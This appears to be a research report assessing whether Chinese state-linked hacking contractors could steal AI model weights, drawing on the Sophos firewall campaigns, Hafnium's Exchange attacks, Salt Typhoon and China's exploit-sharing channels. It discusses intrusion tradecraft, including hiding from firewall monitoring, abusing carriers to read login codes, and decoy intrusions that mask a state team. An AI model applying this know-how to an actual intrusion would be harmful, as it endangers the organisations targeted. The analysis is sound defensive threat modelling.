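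From about 2022 the attackers chose fewer victims and worked on them by hand. In March 2022 Sophos found that someone had been using a new zero-day against a government department during debt negotiations over China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The attackers had left a custom rootkit (malware that hides its own presence) with a file name that imitated Sophos's own. In 2023 Sophos discovered malware on an intelligence agency's firewall. The malware survived upgrades of the device's software by copying itself into each one. The attackers also learned to stop infected firewalls from reporting to Sophos, and later stopped their own test machines from reporting too.

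Sophos describes the attackers as patient and unusually knowledgeable about the inner workings of its products, and says it has rarely seen such commitment in nearly 40 years. But it would be a mistake to credit all this to Sichuan Silence. Sophos connected different parts of the activity with different people, and often with nobody in particular:

| Activity | Whom the evidence points to |
|---|---|
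| Mass attack, April 2020 | Sichuan Silence, according to Sophos (medium confidence) and US prosecutors |
| Exploit in development, July 2020 | gbigmao, so probably Sichuan Silence; the user of the exploit is unknown |
| Mass attack, June 2020, and the rootkit of 2022 | "TStark", an unidentified user of test devices, with links to Chengdu |
| Attack on older Cyberoam firewalls, November 2020 | APT31, a group linked to China, according to France's cybersecurity agency |
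| Malware that loads before the operating system, August 2022 | Test device in Chengdu; no named company, and no known victims |
| Intrusion at a nuclear regulator, 2022–23 | Nobody named; one tool in common with Volt Typhoon, another group linked to China |
| Bypass of an earlier patch, November 2023 | A separate group that Sophos does not name |

The evidence linking TStark to the attacks is strong, but it doesn't identify an employer. Sophos found the same rootkit file on TStark's devices and on victims' firewalls, and saw TStark testing it in February 2022, a month before Sophos discovered the attacks. One of TStark's firewalls was previously registered to a former researcher at a Chengdu university.

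Sophos also concluded, with high confidence, that people in the Sichuan region developed exploits that several state-sponsored groups then used, with different aims and tools. It concluded with medium confidence that researchers around Chengdu's universities share flaws with both vendors and contractors. In March 2022, Sophos paid a researcher $20,000 for reporting the zero-day that attackers were already using against the government department. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but the device's IP address was in China. If exploits circulate like this, a contractor's own research staff are a poor guide to which exploits it can get.

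### Powerock and the Exchange flaws

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese state group it called Hafnium had been using four zero-days in Exchange Server, its mail software. The attacks affected the version customers run on their own machines, according to TechTarget's *Timeline of Microsoft Exchange Server attacks raises questions*. An FBI official quoted by the Justice Department said Hafnium had targeted over 60,000 US organisations and broken into more than 12,700.

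The charges against Xu Zewei cover these attacks as well as the alleged theft of COVID-19 research described above. Xu was Powerock's general manager, and his co-defendant Zhang Yu was a director of Shanghai Firetech, according to iTnews' *Alleged 'Hafnium' hacker-for-hire extradited to the United States*. Prosecutors allege that the two men began exploiting Exchange in late 2020 under the direction of the MSS's Shanghai bureau, and left web shells on the servers so they could regain access.

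The US Department of Justice alleges that Xu told Zhang on 30 January 2021 that he had broken into the network of a second university in Texas. On 28 February, he reported his successes to an MSS officer, who told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from another officer. The ministry therefore seems to have been tracking results that Xu did not have. The two men also broke into an international law firm's network and searched its mailboxes for "Chinese sources", "MSS" and "HongKong". These search terms fit the interests of a counterintelligence service better than those of a company looking for something to sell.

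Italian police arrested Xu in July 2025 while he was on holiday in Milan, and Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026. He pleaded not guilty, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that he denies any part in Chinese government hacking and calls his arrest a case of mistaken identity. Zhang is still at large. In October, Greig (2026) reported in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker* that the State Department was offering the reward for information on Zhang's whereabouts. Greig mentioned no verdict against Xu.

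Nobody has leaked Powerock's files, so its abilities are harder to judge than i-Soon's. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese firms linked to Salt Typhoon behind dozens of tech patents*, it closed in April 2021, just over a month after Microsoft's announcement. More is known about Firetech. SentinelLABS's *China's Covert Capabilities* found that companies connected with Hafnium had registered more than ten patents for intrusive data-collection tools. Firetech's patents cover remote collection of evidence from routers and Apple devices, among other things. The Record reported that nobody had previously documented any Hafnium-related group as able to recover files remotely from Apple computers.

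Dakota Cary of SentinelOne told The Hacker News (2025) that Firetech had a wider range of tools than anything publicly attributed to Hafnium, and that it might have sold some to other regional MSS offices. That is plausible, but a patent describes a product without showing that it works. If several customers use one company's tools, analysts may see several groups and underestimate the company that supplied them.

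### Did the contractors find the Exchange flaws?

When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not say who found the Exchange flaws. DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, discovered some of them independently of Hafnium and told Microsoft about them, reportedly in December 2020. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* relays the findings of the security firm ESET, which saw ten hacking groups using the flaws, six of them before Microsoft released its patch. Two groups sometimes find the same zero-day independently, but six doing so at once is almost unheard of, so somebody must have been sharing the exploit.

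On 27 February 2021, Microsoft told DEVCORE that the patches were almost ready, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unusual web shells began to multiply the same day, and several groups seem to have started attacking over the next two days. Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* describes a suspicion that exploit code leaked before the patch. Microsoft shares details of flaws in advance with selected security companies so that their products can protect customers. It examined at least two Chinese members of this programme, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak*. DEVCORE denied sharing anything or being hacked, and Microsoft said it had "no indication" of a leak from inside the company,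 Breaking Defense (2021) reported.

A leak just before the patch would explain the late surge, but not Xu's earlier attack. If the indictment is right, he had hacked the Texas university by 30 January, four weeks before the surge, so he must have had the exploit before most of the other groups. He could have got it in at least three ways: he or his colleagues found the flaws themselves, someone stole DEVCORE's research, or the MSS officers who supervised him supplied the exploit. Nothing published so far shows how he got it. Powerock's case is therefore good evidence that a contractor could use zero-days, but weak evidence that it could find them. The evidence that Sichuan Silence could find them is stronger, because Sophos watched the exploits being tested.

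The surge also helps explain the enormous number of victims. As Schneier points out in *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, an attacker whose zero-day is still secret has reason to use it only on valuable targets. Once a patch is coming, the exploit will soon be worth much less, so it makes sense to put a web shell on every vulnerable server while there is time. Patching does not remove a shell already there. Hundreds were still on US servers at the end of March 2021, and the FBI got a court's permission to delete them in April.

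So the 12,700 victims do not show that Hafnium was careless from the start. Such an attacker would probably include an AI developer in the small group of targets it attacks first, before a patch exists and while nobody is looking for the exploit.

### Networks of hijacked devices

Some contractors sell the means to hide attacks rather than the attacks. Integrity Technology Group, the listed company mentioned earlier, is the best-known example. In September 2024 the FBI took control of a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices that the FBI said the company ran. Customers could log in to an application and send commands to the infected devices. Security firms had been tracking the hackers behind this activity under the name Flax Typhoon.

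QTFY, the group employed by Nanjing Xinjiuwei, provided a similar service. Greig (2026), in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*, explains that QTFY's scanner, QScan, looked for vulnerable household and office devices and infected them automatically. Customers could then use QTRouter to route their traffic through these devices, so that an attack seemed to come from another country or from near the victim. QTFY exploited devices in more than 130 countries. Both tools depended on a few internet domains written into their code, a weakness that a more careful designer would have planned for, and they stopped working when the FBI seized those domains in August 2026.

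The Justice Department (2026) lists NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the US Senate among QTFY's victims, but does not say how far the intruders got in each case. According to Greig, they tried to exploit a flaw in a VPN product at NASA in 2019. Nothing in these accounts suggests that QTFY needed a zero-day.

Such networks mainly make it less effective for an AI developer to block or distrust connections from abroad, which is a simple defence. They do not by themselves give attackers access to the developer's systems.

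### How far would a zero-day carry an attacker towards the weights?

Sichuan Silence and Powerock could break into even careful organisations that kept their systems patched, because Sophos and Microsoft had not yet released patches for the flaws they exploited. But a zero-day is not enough to put a contractor above OC3, because RAND already assumes in its SL3 measures that the attacker may have one. The April 2020 attack on Sophos firewalls took months of preparation and a lot of infrastructure, and it looks like a good OC3 operation. Hafnium is harder to place. MSS officers supervised Xu and kept lists of other intrusions, so he may have been one part of an OC4 operation.

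An exploit for an edge device or mail server gets the attacker through the first of a theft's four stages. In the earlier illustration, where the attacker has a 70% chance of passing each stage, making entry certain would raise the overall chance of success only from about 24% to about 34%.

It can also help with later stages. In September 2022 Sophos and Microsoft investigated an intrusion at a large Asian financial company. The attackers, whom Sophos does not identify, had captured passwords typed into the firewall's web interface and used them to copy login credentials from the server that manages accounts for the whole network. Those credentials would let them pose as many of the company's staff. At an AI developer this would be very dangerous if the systems that hold the weights accepted the same logins. At SL3 a stolen login should not be enough, because even authorised staff cannot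 easily copy the weights.

A hijacked firewall might also help an attacker get the data out. Companies often monitor outgoing traffic at the firewall, and the attackers whom Sophos followed became good at stopping its devices from reporting their activity. If only the firewall enforces a limit on outgoing data, that limit offers little protection once an attacker controls the firewall, which is a good argument for the hardware limits that RAND asks for at SL4.

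Mail servers are probably less useful targets than firewalls. A developer that relies on hosted email has no Exchange server of its own to break into, and a sensible developer would not keep weights on a mail server. Stolen email could still show an attacker who is allowed to handle the weights and which systems they use, which would help the attacker choose whom to phish or bribe.

Xu allegedly entered the Texas university's network at least 31 days before Microsoft released its patch. An unrestricted copy of the weights might take only about two days, so an intruder with that long inside an AI developer before any warning would have had enough time. The intruder would still have had to get from the mail server to the machines that hold the weights, and no published account of Sichuan Silence or Powerock shows either company making a comparable move through a network.

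## What does the hacking of telephone carriers show about contractor skill?

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group linked to China that has broken into telephone and internet carriers around the world. The group moved deep into large networks and stayed there, which nobody has shown Sichuan Silence or Powerock doing. Western governments have linked three private companies to these intrusions. The campaign could be the best available evidence of what contractors can do after a break-in, but that depends on what the companies did and how well the carriers defended themselves.

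### What the hackers took and how long they stayed

The campaign became public in 2024. The hackers breached at least nine US carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) also lists Viasat, Charter and Windstream, and puts total victims in the hundreds. In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, estimated that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries (CyberScoop, 2026). China has repeatedly denied involvement.

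The hackers sought the dates, times and recipients of calls and texts for a large number of customers. They got the audio of calls and the content of texts for far fewer people, many of whom worked in government or politics, according to Fortune (2024). They targeted the phones of top politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. They also got into the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. Machtinger said they had stolen information from "well over a million Americans directly", according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026).

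The FBI says the campaign had begun by 2019, about five years before the public learned of it. The hackers may have spent much less time than that inside any one carrier.

Removing the hackers has been difficult. US officials began investigating in late spring 2024, and in December they confirmed that the hackers still had access, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Publicity did not stop the campaign either. Recorded Future found that the group had breached devices linked to seven more telecommunications companies, including Comcast and MTN, after February 2025, according to The Record. In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that intelligence agencies gave him conflicting assessments but that he believed the hackers were "still inside", according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner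 concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had provided no proof of removing them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. A senator's belief is weak evidence, but the hackers' removal was still unconfirmed in February 2026.

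The joint advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, August 2025) explains why removing the hackers is so hard. They keep several ways into a network, and they often take over mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. If the defenders close one entrance, the hackers learn of the investigation and can hide the others. The agencies therefore suggest finding all the entrances before closing them together. Even this can prompt the hackers to hide better in other victims' networks.

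### What did the three companies do?

Agencies from 13 countries signed the advisory. They wrote that the intrusions "have been linked to" Chinese entities including at least three companies that supply several PLA and MSS units with cyber products and services: Sichuan Juxinhe, Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie and Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong.

This wording leaves open who broke into the carriers. A company could have sold the hackers tools, servers or software for sorting call records without entering a carrier's network. The data firm Kharon pointed out that the agencies gave no further information about how the companies operate. The agencies also said only that the activity "partially overlaps" with what security firms call Salt Typhoon.

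Others have made stronger claims. In January 2025 the US government sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe for "direct involvement in the Salt Typhoon cyber group", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025). The sanction covers only one of the three companies, and "direct involvement" could mean many things. SentinelOne's *Malicious Apprentice* makes the strongest claim, that two men, Yu Yang and Qiu Daibing, hacked more than 80 carriers through their work at the named companies. It identifies them as the co-owners of Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong, and Yu also owns half of Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. SentinelOne relies on company records, joint patents and a LinkedIn profile, which are good evidence of who owns the companies but don't show that either man hacked a carrier.

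The three companies may not all be true contractors. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* raises the possibility that Sichuan Juxinhe and Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong are fronts. If they are, the hackers might be government employees, and we could learn little about private firms from the campaign. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes all three as part of a wider commercial market that includes security companies, data brokers and hackers for hire.

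In August 2026 the US House Select Committee on China reported in *Stranger Pings* (2026) that three much larger companies, the state-owned carriers China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, still had equipment and network connections in the United States, although regulators had denied or revoked their licences. According to The Record's *Chinese telcos maintain deep US presence despite Salt Typhoon links*, the committee found technical data connecting Salt Typhoon with China Mobile's infrastructure but declined to say that the company took part directly. Chen's *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that the claims have no factual basis.

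The finding about China Mobile is weak evidence of complicity, because a big carrier carries traffic for many customers and knows little about most of it. But if state-owned carriers did help, the hackers had a trusted position inside US networks that no small contractor could have bought. That kind of state resource separates OC4 from OC3.

So the campaign is good evidence of what a Chinese state operation can do with contractors among its suppliers, but much weaker evidence of what Sichuan Juxinhe or neighbouring firms could do alone.

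### Neglected equipment or expert work?

The hackers mostly didn't need sophisticated exploits to get in. The agencies wrote that they were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that nobody had observed them using a zero-day. One of the flaws, in Cisco network equipment, dates from 2018. The hackers also routinely exploited weak passwords, such as "cisco" for a Cisco device. Machtinger said foreign intelligence agencies do use zero-days against well-defended systems, but "it is not what we saw in Salt Typhoon".

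The carriers had been easy targets for years. In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's telephone networks. According to Gallagher, CISA kept the report from the public for four years. One of the weaknesses it described was SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to exchange signals. A former US official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in. In December 2024, CISA and the FBI advised carriers to keep a list of their devices and change default passwords, among other things, and a carrier that needed this advice may not have met even SL1.

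The agencies' statement about zero-days is less conclusive than it sounds, because they also call the hackers' means of entry "a critical information gap". The hackers deleted logs, so investigators may have missed an exploit. Still, an attacker with a good zero-day has no reason to use it on a router when the password "cisco" will let them in.

T-Mobile's experience suggests that an attentive carrier could stop the same hackers. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the company's engineers noticed someone running commands on its routers to map the network, and removed the intruders before they reached customer data. Underhill (2026), in *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers*, traces the intrusion to equipment connected to another carrier. T-Mobile's security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised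 system's cable. This is largely T-Mobile's own account. The company had also been searching for months and recognised commands already associated with Salt Typhoon, a warning the first victims did not have.

The hackers showed more skill after they got in. They recorded administrators' logins as they crossed the network, then tried to use them to reach more devices. They relied heavily on the routers' own functions, which attract less attention than malware, and ran their tools in a part of the router that owners rarely monitor. They sent stolen data out through busy points in the network, where it was hard to notice. This work requires a thorough knowledge of carrier equipment, though not secret exploits.

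That knowledge may not be very rare. SentinelOne found that Yu and Qiu entered a student contest run by Cisco's training academy in 2012, and that Qiu's team came third in China. They represented Southwest Petroleum University, whose computer science degree has the education ministry's lowest rating, C-. Cisco's academy has trained more than 200,000 students in China. If the two men did take part in the hacking, they seem to have started with Cisco's training rather than an elite government programme. Other contractors could hire people with the same background.

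The hackers also made small mistakes. They reused the same few file names, which defenders could search for. In at least one intrusion, they typed a command that only restored a default setting, and the agencies could not work out why.

The hackers got in because the carriers neglected their security, and that neglect probably also explains much of how long they stayed. But they kept their access even after the FBI and several very large companies had started looking for them, which neglect alone does not explain. i-Soon was far less disciplined. Its staff named victims openly in chats and lost access to some of them. The campaign as a whole belongs in OC4 because of its length, its reach and the intelligence services behind it.

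It is unclear how much of this skill would carry over to an AI developer. A developer has routers too, but it keeps its weights on servers that a router specialist may know little about. It is also easier to hide stolen call records in a carrier's traffic than to hide terabytes leaving a storage system that normally sends out very little data.

### Using a carrier against an AI developer

An attacker who can't break into a developer may be able to break into its telephone company. The agencies warned that data from carriers, hotels and transport firms can let Chinese intelligence "identify and track their targets' communications and movements around the world". The known targets are mostly politicians, officials and China specialists, so this table's uses against AI staff are inferences.

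| What a carrier could expose | How it might help a thief | What encryption and hardware keys change |
|---|---|---|
| Records of calls and texts | Shows who works with whom, and so whom to phish or bribe | Encrypted apps hide most contacts, but ordinary calls still appear |
| Phone locations | Shows where staff live, travel and meet | Nothing |
| Content of calls and texts | Reveals projects, passwords and personal troubles | End-to-end encryption hides it |
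| Login codes sent by text | Lets a thief with a stolen password log in | Hardware keys remove the need for codes |
| The developer's internet traffic | Reveals suppliers, data centres and any unprotected logins | Encryption hides the content but not the destination or the volume |
| Wiretap requests | Could show whether police are listening to a recruited employee | Nothing |

Text-message codes are probably the most direct danger, because an intruder who can read texts at the carrier can read the codes. Employees can instead log in with a hardware key, a small device that they plug in or tap. Its secret never leaves the device, and it responds only to the genuine site, so nothing useful to an intruder passes through the carrier. But if an employee who loses a key can get back in with a text message or a phone call to the help desk, an intruder at the carrier can try to get in the same way.

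The hackers also used carriers' connections to customers to enter the customers' networks. This should give them little access to a developer that treats its carrier as untrusted, encrypts all traffic on the link and requires a separate login for each internal system. Machtinger recommended similar measures, and said it was as important "to lock the doors inside the house" as the front door.

Encryption and hardware keys would therefore keep an intruder at the carrier from getting the content of staff messages, staff logins or the weights. They would do much less to hide who the staff are and where they go, which an intelligence service needs to know to recruit an insider. They also can't protect data the hackers already have. Machtinger expects the Chinese government to keep the stolen data "in perpetuity" and combine it with everything else it steals, so a researcher hired today may appear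 in call records stolen years ago, along with relatives and former colleagues.

A contractor might not have this data. i-Soon could search one Kazakh carrier's call records itself, but a firm hired to attack a US developer would probably need the MSS or the PLA to share what Salt Typhoon collected.

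## Can the state supply the exploits that contractors lack?

Officials can give a contractor exploits as well as phone records, and these would most help a company like i-Soon, which could not write its own. China has spent almost a decade collecting software flaws from its researchers, and the i-Soon chats describe how some of these flaws reach contractors. How much they help a weak firm depends on how new they are when they arrive and on what else the job requires.

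### Hacking contests

Chinese teams came to dominate Pwn2Own, an annual contest in Vancouver where hackers win money by breaking into fully updated products. Their share of the prize money rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2017 (Uren, 2024, *How China’s Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers*). In 2017 the head of Qihoo 360, China's leading antivirus company, said that flaws were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China. By 2018 the government had barred Chinese researchers from competing abroad. A domestic replacement, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu that November. Under a regulation from the same year, any flaw found at a domestic contest must be reported to the MPS.

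The first Tianfu Cup is still the best example of attackers using a flaw from a hacking contest. A competitor won a prize for breaking into an iPhone, and attackers later used the same flaw against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority, through websites they visited. The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy* relays the allegation that the Chinese government acquired the flaw for this purpose and kept it secret. The allegation is against the government, not a named contractor. Uren knew of only one other case in which attackers used a flaw soon after its disclosure at a contest or conference, and they targeted Hong Kong pro-democracy groups. Both cases served internal security, so they are weak evidence that contest flaws go to people who hack foreign companies.

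At the 2021 Tianfu Cup hacking contest, competitors demonstrated 30 successful exploits against US products and earned $1.9 million. The 2023 contest shifted towards Chinese products, and the contest was not held in the next two years. It returned in January 2026, and the research group Natto Thoughts believes the MPS now organises it, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. Foreign products were targets again, including Windows 11, Chrome and VMware ESXi (which companies use to run many virtual servers on one machine), according to VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*. The prize pool was only about $140,000. Nobody published the results, so outsiders can no longer judge how much the contest produces.

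### The 2021 reporting rule and the MSS database

The rule on reporting flaws, in force since September 2021, applies to far more than contests. Companies doing business in China have 48 hours to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in their own products or in products they use, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). Independent researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's maker, who then has to report it. The ministry passes the reports to the MPS and to China's national computer emergency team. That team's partners include the Beijing office of an MSS bureau and Topsec, a PLA contractor linked to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem. A bug that a phone maker's engineers find can therefore reach an intelligence service and a contractor through official channels.

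The government has punished at least one company under the rule. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software with millions of users, and told the maker but not the authorities. The industry ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba.

The MSS also runs the national database to which i-Soon had to submit flaws each year. Companies join voluntarily, and their number grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. They also cite Recorded Future's 2017 finding that the ministry probably held back serious flaws from publication so that its hackers could use them. The ministry then wiped the database's historical data from its website.

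Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that China probably has one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. That seems likely, but the size of the reserve is a poor guide to what an attacker could use on a given day, because software makers keep patching flaws. In 2018–19 they took only about nine days to patch a flaw after it was reported. If a researcher tells the maker and the ministry at about the same time, officials have only about nine days to use the flaw, plus however long the victim takes to install the patch.

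Flaws stay usable much longer when the maker never hears about them, and there are some signs that the state keeps such flaws to itself. One Chinese database used to publish a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year but published only ten in 2022. A foreign company that complied with the rule also noticed a sharp fall in reports from China about its products. Microsoft thought the rule had probably contributed to Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days, though it had less than a year of data.

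### From the ministry to a contractor

In one of the leaked chats, i-Soon's founders understood that the MPS gives the Tianfu Cup flaws to Jiangsu province every year. One of them wrote that the flaws "will not be given to all provinces" and guessed that the recipients are all "strong provinces", in the translation that HarfangLab quotes. Bernsen found that the founders then asked their contacts about the latest batch and learned that it had gone to the police in the city of Wuxi.

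The Wuxi police had only proofs of concept, which may do no more than crash a program. Somebody still had to find out whether the flaws could be exploited reliably, on which versions, and whether doing so would alert the victim. The founders remarked that iPhone flaws are hard to exploit and decided to wait until other people's finished tools "spread".

They described other arrangements. Some provincial offices give finished tools to lower branches. Others ask a city or prefecture for a list of targets, break in themselves and hand back the access. Cities can also pass "semi-finished" flaws to companies to complete, which i-Soon's chief executive compared to a "group writing assignment". A firm with better engineers than i-Soon's could benefit from this work.

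The founders had little reason to make any of this up in private, but they were partly guessing, and the chats do not show that i-Soon ever used a flaw from the contest to break into anyone's systems. Insurance Journal reported that Bernsen later called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the MPS, and that level of confidence seems about right.

These are also police channels, and the police are the customer least likely to want an AI model. HarfangLab thinks it fair to assume that flaws in the national database are passed on the same way, but nobody has leaked the equivalent MSS chats. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by a US congressional commission, states that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government and often employs contractors, but the ministry could do both without giving contractors the flaws. More directly, a 2021 US indictment alleges that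 provincial MSS officers gave malware and assessments of flaws to a company called Hainan Xiandun for use against foreign governments. But Bernsen describes Hainan Xiandun as an MSS front, so the case is weaker evidence about what the ministry gives to real companies.

### Elite researchers and contract hackers

In *From World Champions to State Assets*, published by War on the Rocks, Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich divides China's civilian hackers into two groups. Elite researchers publicly find flaws, mostly in Western products, through contests and the bug bounty programs of Apple, Google and Microsoft. Contract hackers avoid publicity and run operations against foreign targets. Security agencies collect flaws from the researchers and pass them to the contract hackers, so a researcher can contribute to an intrusion without knowing about it.

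The researchers are very good. They supplied 27% of the flaws reported to the three companies' programmes between 2017 and 2023. But a few people found many of these flaws. Yuki Chen made nearly 70% of his Qihoo 360 team's submissions to Microsoft. After he left in 2020 to help found Cyber Kunlun, Qihoo's submissions to Microsoft fell sharply and Cyber Kunlun's rose.

Some of these people would not want to help with an intrusion. Qidan He, a star of Pwn2Own, lost his job at the online retailer Pinduoduo after refusing to carry out what he called hacking attacks for the company. Some Chinese researchers have told Uren's newsletter that they want to improve security everywhere and are not nationalists. The state still gets their discoveries through the reporting rule, but the rule cannot make them willing to carry out intrusions.

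The two groups have business ties. The Pangu Team, famous for breaking into iPhones, belongs to Qi Anxin, the large security company that gave i-Soon work and money and helps to organise the Tianfu Cup. Benincasa (2025), in *The Pangu Team*, calls the team a member of i-Soon's "exploit-sharing network". In the chats that Bernsen quotes, i-Soon asks only for help with Android puzzles for a student hacking contest, but this does show that its managers could ask such people for favours. Qihoo 360 had also invested in i-Soon, and its venture arm funded NoSugarTech, the competitor that supplied i-Soon's QQ flaw.

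Some companies belong in both groups. DomainTools found that Knownsec had teams labelled for "military industry" and "intelligence" besides its research laboratory. A firm like Knownsec or Sichuan Silence would need much less from the state than i-Soon did.

Benincasa also asks how his own account fits with a finding by Mandiant, Google's security firm, that Chinese state groups exploited more zero-days than those of any other country, even though the elite researchers report their flaws to the makers, who fix them. He wonders whether the hackers combine several flaws, or whether the victims are slow to patch or careless. If victims' carelessness explains most of these attacks, a hardened developer has less to fear from this supply than the totals suggest.

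### How far could supply from above lift a weak firm?

Exploits are expensive. Experts interviewed for *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) said that an exploit for a widely used product can take 6 to 18 months of full-time work, partly because modern products often require a chain of several flaws. A former US official said that a researcher might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that the price could reach $750,000 to $1 million by the time a government bought it. The top of that range equals the entire budget RAND assigns to an OC3 operation. A contractor that gets such an exploit free from a provincial office therefore has something it could not normally afford.

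Using a finished exploit also takes far less skill than writing one. A mediocre team with a good firewall exploit could enter a well-maintained network about as easily as a state team could, at least until the maker discovered the flaw, which can take a while. According to Uren, Dutch military intelligence found that a Chinese state group had known about a flaw in Fortinet firewalls for at least two months before Fortinet announced it, and had infected 14,000 devices in that time. The Dutch did not link the group to a named company. If the group had shared the exploit with a firm like i-Soon, an AI developer that installed every patch on the day it came out would still have been vulnerable for those two months.

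Exploits for edge devices may also be easier to spare. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed brokers' price lists and found that these exploits sell for much less than other kinds. An agency that would never lend out its best iPhone exploit might be willing to share one for a firewall.

AI may make flaws less scarce. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Qihoo 360 announced a Chinese counterpart to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, in June 2026. The company's founder said its system had found 3,432 flaws, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). This is more than the MSS database's 151 partners have to submit in a year. But the government had confirmed only 105 of them, and the founder admitted that the system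 was 20–30% behind US models.

### Why the best exploits may stay with the state

An exploit loses most of its value once a defender notices it, and every additional user makes that more likely. An official with a rare exploit would have good reason not to give it to a company as careless about secrecy as i-Soon. The state also has its own hackers to supply. DeSombre Bernsen reports that some of the best graduates go straight to high-end teams in the MSS and the PLA, and those teams would presumably get the best tools first. Even among the police, only the "strong provinces" seem to have received the contest flaws.

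Contractors may therefore get many exploits late, when they are about to lose much of their value anyway. The late rush of attacks on Exchange servers would fit this pattern, though Xu Zewei's alleged earlier use of the flaws would not. DeSombre Bernsen says China uses late exploits more than the United States does. They still work well against organisations that take months to patch, but are much less useful against a developer that patches within hours.

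The state seems most likely to ration exploits that are hard to replace, such as a full exploit chain for the latest iPhone. Rationing is less likely to keep firewall exploits from contractors, so a developer should assume that a contractor could have a working firewall zero-day.

The contractor would then need other exploits, or stolen logins, to get from the firewall to the weights. Flaws from contests and the national databases could help with common products such as Windows or ESXi. They would help less with software that the developer wrote itself, such as a tool that controls access to the weights, because no contest offers a prize for breaking it and few people outside the company have seen it. Someone would have to study that software from inside the network and write an exploit for that one victim, which i-Soon could not have done.

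### What the state can hand over

Bernsen says any operation needs a way in, malware, a means of controlling the malware, and a trained operator. The state can give a contractor the first three in a day, but training an operator takes years. A contractor whose staff could already work quietly inside a hostile network would probably not be short of exploits.

The table applies this to the parts of an OC4 theft. Only some entries rest on known cases, and the rest are inferences from what the work involves.

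| Part of the operation | Can the state give it to a contractor? |
|---|---|
| Finished exploit for a firewall or mail server | Yes, though perhaps late |
| Proof of concept | Only usefully to a firm with its own exploit developers |
| A foothold in the victim's network | Yes; provincial police already hand access to lower branches, according to the i-Soon chats |
| Implants and relay networks | Yes; contractors and officials already use some of the same ones |
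| Names, passwords and phone records of the developer's staff | In part; an officer can pass on what one job needs, but is unlikely to share whole collections |
| Protection from arrest | Yes, inside China |
| Stealth and judgement over months | No; the firm must already have people with the experience |
| Recruiting an insider or entering a building | Mostly no; this needs intelligence officers, though a firm could help to find candidates |
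| Deciding when to risk a rare exploit or a source | No; the agency that owns them would want to decide |

Given everything in the first six rows, i-Soon could have broken in as well as an OC4 attacker, but once inside it would have been only as capable as an OC2 or OC3 attacker. A firm with better operators, perhaps one like Sichuan Silence, could carry out much more of an OC4 operation under the direction of MSS officers.

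An OC5 operation is harder to share with contractors, because a state would be reckless to give its most secret methods and oldest footholds to a company whose files might leak. A contractor could still do small jobs for such an operation without knowing their purpose.

The state could also reverse the roles, with a contractor using an exploit from the MSS to get into the developer's network and then handing its access to a government team to search for the weights. The developer's security staff might see a clumsy intrusion by a known contractor, remove its implants and close the case without noticing the better team already inside.

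## Does a large volume of attacks threaten a hardened target?

Most contractors are probably more like i-Soon than Sichuan Silence, but there are many of them, and together they attack far more organisations than a few elite state teams could. RAND noted that a class of attacker is more likely to succeed at least once if it mounts many operations. How much this helps depends on why the attempts fail and whether anyone has a reason to keep trying the same developer.

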